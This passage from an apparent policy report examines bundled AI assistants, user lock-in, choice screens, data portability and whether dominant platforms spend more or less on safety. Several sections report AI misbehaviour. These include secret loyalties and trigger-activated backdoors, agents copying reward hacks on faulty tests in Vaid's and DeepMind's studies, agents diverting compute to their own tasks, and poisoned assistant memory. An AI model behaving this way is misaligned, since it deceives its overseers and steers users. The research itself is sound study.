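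The evidence on whether suspicion protects people is mixed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan chatbots changed people's opinions and how they divided a budget, even against their own party's position. Recognising the bias helped little. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had read beforehand that it was biased. Some of them also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician they opposed. A pointed warning beforehand may protect people better than noticing the bias themselves, but an owner that wanted to steer people would have no reason to give one.

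### Hidden loyalty to the owner

The most worrying version of this is a secret loyalty, in which someone has trained a model to serve one person or organisation while appearing neutral. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists it alongside systematic ideological bias and backdoors, which make a system misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The paper's example of a backdoor is a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield. An assistant with a secret loyalty might answer fairly on nearly everything and slant its answers only when people asked about its owner's court cases, or in the week before an election. Testers who didn't know which subject or week to check could easily miss it.

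There is no evidence that any of the six assistants has such a loyalty. The closest public example was easy to see and, according to xAI, unintended. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said when people asked for its opinion. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and so tried to align itself with its maker (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. A loyalty built in through training would not show up as a web search or in the published instructions.

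The May 2025 episode makes the worry more plausible in one respect. If xAI's account is right, someone redirected a chatbot on a major social network without permission. The company noticed because the result was absurd. If the owner had ordered a secret loyalty, the company responsible for finding the fault would have wanted it there.

### When different assistants fail together

If people used several assistants from different owners, one owner's mistake or scheme would reach fewer of them. Suppose an assistant goes wrong one day in a hundred. Over a year, a single assistant with a billion users and ten assistants with 100 million each would affect the same number of people on average. But the single assistant would affect all billion at once, on three or four days, while ten independent ones would almost never all fail on the same day. Although wrong phone numbers do about as much harm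 whether or not everyone gets them at once, a political slant does more harm if it reaches everyone in the week of an election.

The benefit depends on the assistants failing independently. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decisions rely on the same system or on very similar ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms hiring from the same applicants. An algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either firm's staff could. But if both firms use it, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes. A separate ranking would have added new information. The two firms can end up with worse employees overall than if neither had used the algorithm.

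Faults may also affect the same people every time. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably made this more likely, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. It is therefore uncertain how many of Gemini's mistakes Siri AI has picked up by learning from Gemini's answers.

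Models from unrelated companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers chosen at random on four-option questions would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

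This makes a second opinion less useful. If two assistants each get 5% of questions about medicines wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of questions. If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong on 5%, and a user who checks one against the other will be more confident in a wrong answer. Real assistants fall somewhere in between, so having several suppliers still helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

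Agents that exchange work can also pass on bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty automatic test that a correct program could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, but to report the problem instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated.

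Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Separately, at Google DeepMind, 14% of 100 agents cheated on mathematical proofs despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The system had automatically saved fraudulent proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them and learned the method.

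Vaid's experiments differ greatly from WeChat's AI Social test, in which assistants arrange dinner. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. It is unclear whether a consumer assistant would copy a pushy negotiating tactic from another assistant.

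The differences between models are more directly relevant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network that mixed models might therefore slow the spread of cheats, while one that ran every agent on the same model could not count on that. But Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so relying on one company's models to stop the spread would be unwise.

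### Repair, monitoring and staged release

Central control also has safety advantages, the most obvious being that faults can be repaired quickly. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians on the October 2025 version of GPT-5, which it estimates cut poor responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. Compliance on the difficult suicide and self-harm test rose from 77 to 91%. If those compliance rates held for the 1.5 million people in the earlier example, 210,000 fewer people a week would get a poor answer. These are the company's own estimates, but no campaign to make users more careful could plausibly achieve as much so quickly.

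A large owner can also detect rare problems. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of its weekly users. A start-up with 10,000 weekly users would have about seven such users, too few to learn much about how its assistant treats them. It might also struggle to pay for clinicians.

Staged release means giving an update to a small share of users first and stopping if something goes wrong. For an assistant with a billion users, the first 1% would still be 10 million people, but that is much better than exposing everybody. Staged release works only if the owner measures the right thing. OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o on a small group, and those users liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release checks and added one afterwards. It also decided that poor behaviour could block a release even when its metrics looked good.

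Central repair can leave every customer waiting for one company, as happened with EchoLeak. It also doesn't undo harm already done. On 15 January, the day after X tightened its rules, 29% of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had identified in its sample were still accessible on X. The owner also has to apply the repair everywhere the assistant is available. Conger and colleagues reported a week later that X's restrictions covered Grok's account on the network, but that Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

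## What exit is left to users

X could have switched off Grok's image feature for everyone, but each user could decide only about their own use. The six cases differ in how easily people can switch off a bundled assistant, use another alongside it or leave the platform.

| Assistant | Switching it off | Using another beside it | Leaving the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Not possible, though users can keep it out of single chats | Separate apps; also ChatGPT and others inside WhatsApp in Europe | Means losing contacts and groups |
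| Meta AI for teenagers | Not possible, even for parents; Meta has suspended the characters | Separate apps | Means losing touch with friends on Instagram |
| Xiaowei in WeChat | No known switch in the test version | Separate apps; some phone makers' assistants can send messages and start calls | Means losing contacts, mini-programs and a way to pay |
| Gemini on Android | Users can choose another default assistant, or none | Separate apps, with less access than Gemini | Means buying another phone and moving years of data |
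| Siri AI on Apple devices | Macs no longer have a single switch for Apple's AI features | Separate apps, or ChatGPT through Siri, without Siri's index | Means buying another device and replacing paid apps |
| Copilot in Windows and Office | Users can uninstall the app and turn it off in each Office program; at work the employer decides | Any assistant, in a browser | Hard at work, where the employer chooses the software |

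heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* reports that people keep asking how to remove Meta AI from WhatsApp, and WhatsApp (2026) confirmed in a March video caption that users cannot turn it off. In WhatsApp, Meta AI reads only what people send it, so ignoring it is almost as good as switching it off for someone whose friends ignore it too. Ignoring Gemini works less well because it has much wider access to people's phones.

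In all six cases people can use another assistant, often for free, but the bundled assistant keeps whatever access it had to their data.

Few people will leave a platform because of its assistant. Internet Policy Review's *The “exit penalty”* describes one person's move from an iPhone to an Android phone in 2026, and finds a stark contrast between the freedom to switch promised by the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the actual experience. The move took place in Japan, so it is weak evidence about how the DMA works, but the difficulties of changing phones are probably similar in both places.

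### When somebody else brings the assistant

None of these exits helps much when a friend or colleague brings the assistant into a shared conversation. According to EFF, when someone calls Meta AI into a chat, Meta can use that part of the conversation to train AI. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting prevents this, but anyone in the chat can normally switch it off. A group's administrator can lock the setting, but nobody can lock it in a one-to-one chat, so the protection there lasts only as long as both people want it. WhatsApp does show a notice when someone changes the setting.

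An employee who avoids Copilot cannot stop a colleague from asking it to summarise an email thread that includes the employee's messages. A customer who emails the company has even less say, and may not know that an assistant will read the message. Someone who needs to contact a hospital or a landlord can hardly avoid the assistant by not writing.

### Hirschman's account of exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how an organisation discovers that its quality has slipped, and what makes it recover. Customers can leave, which costs it money, or stay and complain, so that managers learn what is wrong. Loyalty keeps some of them from leaving at once and gives their complaints time to work. Exit works best when some customers are alert and leave early enough to warn the managers, while others are inert and keep paying until the managers have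 fixed the problem.

But exit can also weaken voice. When quality falls, the first customers to leave are often those who care most about quality, whereas a price rise first drives away those who were barely willing to pay the old price. The customers who care most about quality would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman developed the idea from Nigeria's railways, whose service stayed poor even though lorries competed with them. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers did not force them to improve, and the customers most likely to complain were already using lorries. Such a monopoly may even welcome a little competition, because it loses its most troublesome customers and keeps the rest. Hirschman concluded that the people left behind could sometimes be better off if nobody could leave.

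The people quickest to recognise a flattering answer or an invented statistic probably include many who already have a favourite assistant. If they took their questions to ChatGPT or Claude instead of Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp, Meta would lose some conversations but no WhatsApp accounts, and the people still using Meta AI would be less likely to notice its faults.

The comparison with the railways is imperfect. Meta and Google are competing hard for users of their assistants, so they have more reason than the railways had to care about losing them. Critics also don't have to be customers. The researchers who forced Microsoft to redesign Recall examined it before it was on sale.

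Hirschman also noticed that people sometimes cannot leave completely. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools, so they have a reason to keep complaining about those schools. Someone who never uses Meta AI is in much the same position if their friends bring it into their chats.

Exit also achieves little if every competitor has the same fault, because each firm then gains about as many dissatisfied customers as it loses. Flattery may be such a fault, since all 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed users too readily.

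### Why people keep a default

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to find out why so many Americans use Google. People might prefer it, never think about the alternatives, or have too little experience of them to judge. They recruited desktop users, 2,354 of whom installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and analysed the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches.

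The researchers asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through the setting. This removed inattention and the trouble of finding the right menu as obstacles to switching. Only 1.2% switched to Bing.

The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a search engine without payment. Of the group, 58% switched for the money, and a third of those kept Bing. That is about 19% of everyone who received the offer, compared with 1.2% of the people who chose without a trial. Many people who preferred Google had evidently formed that preference without knowing Bing well.

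The researchers offered a third group $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then left them alone. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. In a survey of those who had stayed, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

The researchers estimated from these results that changing the setting took negligible effort, but that 34% of users never considered the choice. If everyone considered it and knew both products, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have most of the market, so preference explains more of its lead than inertia does.

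The experiment also tested how people respond to worse quality. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to try Bing for two weeks, and for half of them the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. That half rated Bing's results lower, but the researchers could not detect a significant effect on how many kept using it. Their best estimate was a loss of 3.4 percentage points, though the true loss could have been as high as 9. If people put up with search results in reverse order, many will probably put up with an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

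Participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and all used computers. Defaults may be harder to change on phones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that changes search defaults on iPhones. In one version, the list of choices leaves out Google.

### What choice screens have achieved

A choice screen asks people to pick a product instead of giving them a default. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, concludes that such screens rarely take more than 2% of the market from a dominant product. Microsoft had to show European Windows users a choice of browsers from 2010, and Internet Explorer's share fell by only about two points more than in comparable countries. Google lost over ten points of search share in Russia and Turkey, but Russia required a choice screen and also ended Google's exclusive deals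 with phone makers. Turkey did not require a choice screen, and Google lost share there partly because Huawei made the Russian search engine Yandex its default.

Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They compared Firefox use in the EU, where the DMA has required choice screens since March 2024, with use in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the change, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple's devices than it would otherwise have been, but only 12% higher on Android. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Google showed it mainly on new devices. Apple later put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen, whereas Chrome usually kept its place on Android. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

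The two studies are consistent. If a browser with 1% of the market doubles its share, its rivals together lose only one percentage point. A choice screen can therefore help a small competitor survive while hardly affecting the leader.

### What carries over to assistants

Inattention probably keeps people using a built-in assistant, as it does with a default search engine, since they have no more reason to look through the settings for one than for the other. Lack of experience with the alternatives probably has the same effect.

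ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, is often not the default. In an experiment on search engines, 14% of Bing users moved to Google, the more famous product, when researchers asked them to choose. A choice screen for assistants on Android phones might therefore move more people than one for search engines did. OpenAI would probably gain much more from it than a small start-up would.

A built-in assistant is not always a strong default. A browser sends every search from its address bar to the default engine, whereas WhatsApp users have to decide to ask Meta AI something. Copilot's slow uptake suggests that a button is easy to ignore. Gemini, which opens from the home button, is more like a default search engine.

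Using an assistant also teaches people less about its safety than about its convenience. Two weeks of use might show them that it is quick and pleasant, but not what its owner does with their conversations. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) finds that whether people know a platform's policy on training explains a gap in their privacy choices better than indifference does. Better information might therefore lead more of them to leave.

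### How many people use several assistants

Estimates of how many people use more than one assistant vary widely. Apptopia (2026), which analyses app data, found that 86% of American users of chatbot apps used just one in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two, and 3% used three or more. It counted an app only if someone had opened it at least five times in a month. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 assistants, and 17.6% had used just one.

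These figures measure different things. The survey covered keen users and any assistant they had used in the previous six months, so it included ones they had only tried. Apptopia excluded those, but its app data may also miss assistants used in a browser or inside WhatsApp. For most people, a second assistant is probably one they have tried and could return to, rather than one they use routinely.

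Using more than one assistant may be becoming more common. Moore and Moore (2025) reported in *State of Consumer AI 2025* that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another big provider. In early 2026 a16z, the investment firm that published their report, reported that about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini. The two figures may not cover the same users, so the real increase could be smaller.

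### Memory as a reason to stay

Many assistants store facts about their users between conversations. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, one participant checked important information on several models but used only Gemini for hobbies. Gemini already had information about the participant's love of birds, and teaching another model would have taken too much effort. Search users had little stored information to lose by switching, so the negligible switching costs in the search experiment may not apply to assistants.

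*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that leaving an assistant will be emotionally as well as practically difficult for people who have told it about their relationships or how they cope with distress. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the way people use chatbots for companionship. These users may keep using an assistant even when they know it gives them bad advice.

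Assistants can also collect information that nobody typed into them. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works with technology companies to make personal data easier to move, warned about this in its *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024). Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, for example, can record what someone does on them. If only one assistant has such a record, switching to another becomes harder.

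Rivals have built tools to make switching easier. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* gives people a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about them. They paste the answer into Claude, and Anthropic promises that this takes less than a minute. Google offers the same method for Gemini, and its *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that people can also upload their whole chat history from ChatGPT or Claude. In spring 2026 Google did not offer these tools in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK.

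Copying memory this way is easy but unreliable. The new assistant receives only what the old one writes out, and the user may not notice what is missing. The copy could also include mistakes or false information planted by an attacker, which Yair showed was possible with Gemini's memory. People who upload their chats to Gemini also let Google train its models on those chats.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already requires companies to send people's data directly to another service. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that companies rarely do so, although most let people download it.

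### Does ChatGPT show that leaving is easy?

A default position does not guarantee an assistant's success. OpenAI built the most popular assistant without owning a dominant phone system, messenger or office suite. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by early 2026. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. In mid-2026 Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* described Apple Intelligence and Meta AI as losing ground in how readily people thought of them.

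People who took up ChatGPT added a new kind of product to the phones and computers they already had, without having to leave anything. ChatGPT's success isn't typical of independent assistants, since only 6% of adults in the Pew survey used Claude.

ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March 2026 and was 46.4% by the end of May, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. In *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, EMARKETER expects ChatGPT to lose more users to Gemini, largely because of Google's reach. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* notes that Google is also replacing its older Google Assistant with Gemini, so people can become Gemini users without changing their habits. ChatGPT's falling share is partly a sign that its users can leave easily, but Gemini's users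 may not be able to leave as easily once they rely on it to operate their phones.

Independent assistants can already act on computers, where the owner of the system usually allows it. DTI describes people giving OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to their local files and the passwords for their online accounts. It calls this "a wildly insecure path" but says many people take it because the agent is useful. These users avoid depending on a platform's assistant but take on a security risk instead.

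Phones are more restrictive. Doubao lost access to WeChat within days, and Google does not have to open most of Android's features to rivals in the EU until August 2027. ChatGPT's success therefore shows that people can easily get answers from another assistant, but it is much weaker evidence that they could replace one that reads their messages and books their taxis.

### What an off switch, a choice screen and portability would change

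An off switch would let people who want no assistant remove it. If assistants are like search engines, about a third of users would never look at the setting, so the switch might reduce total exposure only slightly. Leaving the assistant off until people ask for it would probably protect more people. But even if few people used the switch, the owner could count how many had rejected its assistant. Meta cannot easily tell people who distrust Meta AI from those who have never noticed it. A switch that also kept a person's messages out of other people's requests to the assistant would help those who cannot leave now, though summaries of group chats would then have gaps.

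The DMA's rule on choice screens also covers virtual assistants, as Vasquez Duque notes, but only those the Commission has formally listed. According to DTI, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and others have asked the Commission to list assistants and chatbots. The browser results suggest showing a choice screen to existing users and assigning the home button to the assistant they choose.

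For search engines, Allcott and colleagues favour asking people to choose after a trial period. They estimate that doing this with Bing as the initial default would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points without making users worse off overall. Making Bing the permanent default would cost the average user $73 a year, because many people strongly prefer Google. A trial period is harder to justify for assistants, since an assistant people hadn't chosen would read their messages for weeks.

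Data portability would mostly help people who have used one assistant for years, and would make little difference to someone who had just bought a phone. It transfers only a copy of what the old assistant has stored, so the new one would still need the operating system's permission to read new messages. It also gives a second company access to intimate conversations. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) has been piloting a registry that checks whether companies receiving such data store it securely and are honest about how they will use it.

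## Do dominant platforms spend more or less on safety?

An off switch or a choice screen protects the people who use it. Whether it also protects other people depends on how the platform's owner responds to losing those users. One view is that owners who cannot lose their users neglect safety. The opposing view is that these owners can best afford to spend on safety and have the least reason to rush.

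### Why captive users might make an owner careless

Losing customers is usually part of the penalty for a company's failure, but that part almost disappears when users cannot easily leave. Meta's chatbot rules for children caused a scandal, for example, but there is no sign that many people left Instagram over them.

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a monopolist supplies too little quality. If a monopolist charges everyone the same price and improves its product slightly, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to leaving. The total benefit to buyers, however, depends on what the improvement is worth to the average buyer. For a given number of buyers, the monopolist therefore supplies too little quality if the marginal buyer values an improvement less than the average buyer does, and too much if the marginal buyer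 values it more.

For example, an improvement might cost $3 per user and be worth $5 to the average user but only $1 to the marginal one. The improvement is worth more than it costs, but the owner would lose $2 per user by making it. Spence traced the problem to prices, which carry no information about how much the other buyers value quality.

Most bundled assistants have no separate price, so the owner has to consider whether a safer assistant would keep people on the platform. The people closest to leaving WhatsApp may be those who use it least. They would gain little from a safer Meta AI, while someone who runs a small business through WhatsApp would gain more but would stay either way. In that case Meta would spend too little on safety. But Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If that is true of WhatsApp, Spence's condition implies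 that Meta would spend too much.

Rivalry can also raise safety spending directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Bad answers lose the agencies money and damage their reputations. Each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it take sales from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because it must bargain over its fees and gets only part of the benefit of its safety work. Google could be in a similar position with Apple if Siri's users blame Apple for mistakes that came from Gemini.

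In Tsoy's model, competition can reduce total spending on safety because it lowers the agencies' profits. A larger market raises spending, which favours big platforms. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

Competition between assistants might benefit users even if all the assistants are biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that someone who can consult several biased assistants may do as well as with one perfectly aligned assistant, if some weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to the user's own. If one assistant favours one airline and a second favours its rival, a traveller who asks both can learn what each would leave out. But consulting several assistants would not remove flattery if they all flatter their users.

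*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many users with different preferences. A fairly weak condition of this kind is enough for everyone to get good results when companies can adapt their assistants to each person. If each company has to offer everyone the same assistant, the market can settle on assistants that give users no useful information. Both results require people to have a real choice of assistants, and Apptopia's data suggest that most Americans who use chatbot apps regularly use only one.

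### Why a large, secure owner might be more careful

Safety work is largely a fixed cost. A company has to write a test for conversations about self-harm only once, however many people use its assistant. If testing costs $100 million, that is 10 cents per user for an assistant with a billion users and $10 per user for one with 10 million. A large owner can therefore afford the work, but may not gain anything by doing it.

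The owner of a dominant platform may gain more from spending on safety than a start-up would, because it has more to lose. A serious fault in Siri AI could hurt iPhone sales, and one in Xiaowei could hurt WeChat's payment business, whereas a start-up has no other business at risk. But part of that loss would come from customers leaving, so the argument is weaker when they can't easily leave.

A platform owner with a secure market position also has less reason to hurry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that firms in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong, all of which are true of AI. It added that concern for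 reputation could have the opposite effect, and that direct studies of AI companies' safety spending were lacking.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to develop AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter e measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

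Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when **s = μ/(en)**, and teams choose full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. If two teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), they take every precaution.

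Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the formulas give a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The model helps explain why a dominant platform might be patient. If WeChat's users will stay even when another company has the better assistant, Tencent minds coming second less, which corresponds to a low e. Tencent's choice of a cheaper, less capable AI model for Xiaowei fits this. But the theoretical model assumes that one team wins everything with a single release, whereas companies update assistants constantly and share the market.

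In most newer models, rivalry speeds up development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. With more companies, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number, they keep racing even when they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. With only a few companies, giving each more resources can make the outcome safer (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*), which supports having a few rich developers.

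One careful company may not slow the others much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories and finds that if one nearly stops its research, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under a common rule. The figure depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Smaller dangers may restrain companies even less. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a low risk of disaster makes racing self-sustaining and rules out a permanent agreement between evenly matched firms to slow down.

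### When lock-in is a reason to hurry

A platform owner with captive users still has a reason to rush its assistant's release if it has to compete for those users to adopt it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms choose between releasing an AI product now and testing it first. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. If this advantage is big enough, both release too early, although they would earn more in total if both waited. *AI Safety and Competition* lists switching costs among the sources of the advantage, since an assistant that has learned someone's habits is harder to replace.

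Lock-in can therefore have opposite effects at different stages. Meta has time to improve its assistant for people who cannot leave WhatsApp. But many of them do not yet use any assistant regularly, and they may stay for years with the first one they rely on. The European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rivals for much the same reason.

Choi and colleagues also find cases in which competition makes firms too slow to release. If the two products are similar, each firm can wait for the other to release first and learn from its mistakes. A dominant platform is well placed to wait, because its users will still be there when it releases its own product.

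A company can own a dominant platform and still fall behind in AI, as Apple did. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and the players who were losing were more drawn to the unsafe option. The players risked much less than a company does, but the result is a reason to consider a platform owner's position in AI as well as in messaging or phones.

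Concentration also has an uncertain effect on faults that owners didn't choose. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from their employers' work to tasks of their own, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When one AI system controls the agents in many firms, it gives more weight to the damage that diversion does to all of them, but it can also gain by pushing down wages, so diversion may rise or fall.

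### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how captivity and size work against each other. Suppose an owner spends s on preventing a serious incident, which would otherwise happen with probability p₀ and cost the owner H. Each additional amount k that it spends cuts the remaining probability by about 63%. The owner minimises its total expected cost:

**s + p₀e^(−s/k) × H**

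The platform should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. That gives s\* = k × ln(p₀H/k), and the remaining risk is k/H. If p₀H is less than k, the platform spends nothing.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The table uses p₀ = 0.5 and k = $50 million. Of the large firm's $1,100 million loss, $950 million is business lost when users leave, and $150 million is fines, compensation and repairs. The small firm is a tenth the size.

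| Owner | Loss from an incident (H) | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, users can leave | $1,100m | about $120m | 4.5% |
| Large, users are captive | $150m | about $20m | 33% |
| Small, users can leave | $110m | about $5m | 45% |
| Small, users are captive | $15m | nothing | 50% |

Firms spend less on safety when their users can't leave, and larger firms spend more. The large firm with captive users is still safer than the small firm whose users can leave, although it spends far less than it would if its users could leave. Ten such small firms would together spend about $48 million, more than the large firm with captive users, but each would still have a 45% risk because each has to pay for the same basic work.

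Which firm is safer depends on the numbers. If fines and repairs cost the large captive firm $100 million instead of $150 million, it would spend nothing on safety, and the small firm would be slightly safer.

Racing also lowers safety spending. Suppose users can leave, and every dollar the large firm spends on safety delays its release enough to lose another dollar of business to a faster rival. Its safety spending falls from $120 million to about $85 million, and its risk doubles to 9%. On these figures, racing offsets only part of the benefit of users being able to leave. The delay would have to cost over $6 for every dollar of safety work before the firm spent as little as it would with captive users.

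The formula applies only to faults that cost the owner money, so it does not cover unnoticed flattery or profitable steering.

### What ratings and tests have found

The most detailed comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The highest possible score is 4.3. One area, "current harms", covers safety test results, privacy and incident handling, among other things.

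| Company | Belongs to a group with a large consumer platform? | Overall score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

The four companies with platforms average 1.21, only slightly below the other five, which average 1.32. The best and worst companies are both stand-alone developers. Among the American companies alone, those with platforms do worse, but the stand-alone developers in China and Europe score as badly as xAI or not much better, which narrows the overall gap.

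The index covers companies with the most capable models, so it leaves out Apple, Microsoft and Tencent, which are three of the five owners in the six cases. It relies mainly on what companies disclose, so a company that discloses little may get a lower grade than its testing deserves. Some of the areas it grades, such as whistleblowing and plans for controlling superhuman AI, have little to do with whether an assistant gives out the wrong phone number.

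The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This supports the argument about racing. Having a secure platform did not free Google or Meta from the pressure to race.

Models rank differently depending on which quality is tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get past four models' safeguards against dangerous requests. The safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of Google's and xAI's could be bypassed cheaply. Google and xAI both belong to platform groups, but four models are too few to show that this was the reason. The results also don't show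 how well the models treat ordinary users.

On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could improve its score by making its model answer fewer harmful requests or refuse fewer harmless ones. Meta AI made both mistakes in Common Sense Media's tests with teenage accounts. But the index rates only models, and a model that scores well can still leak a user's email if the assistant built on it has too much access.

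The companies' own tests are harder to compare, partly because a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that keeps them private. OpenAI published its success rate for difficult conversations about suicide, Apple published no failure rates, and Meta's failure rates came out only in court.

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books, new instructions were enough to make every model tested steer people, which suggests that the owner's business model matters more than whether the assistant is bundled. Stand-alone developers, such as those of ChatGPT and Claude, have made different choices about advertising. A platform already funded by advertising has the customers and sales staff to add sponsored answers quickly, but a stand-alone company under pressure to earn money also has a motive to add them.

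### Hospitals and vehicle inspections

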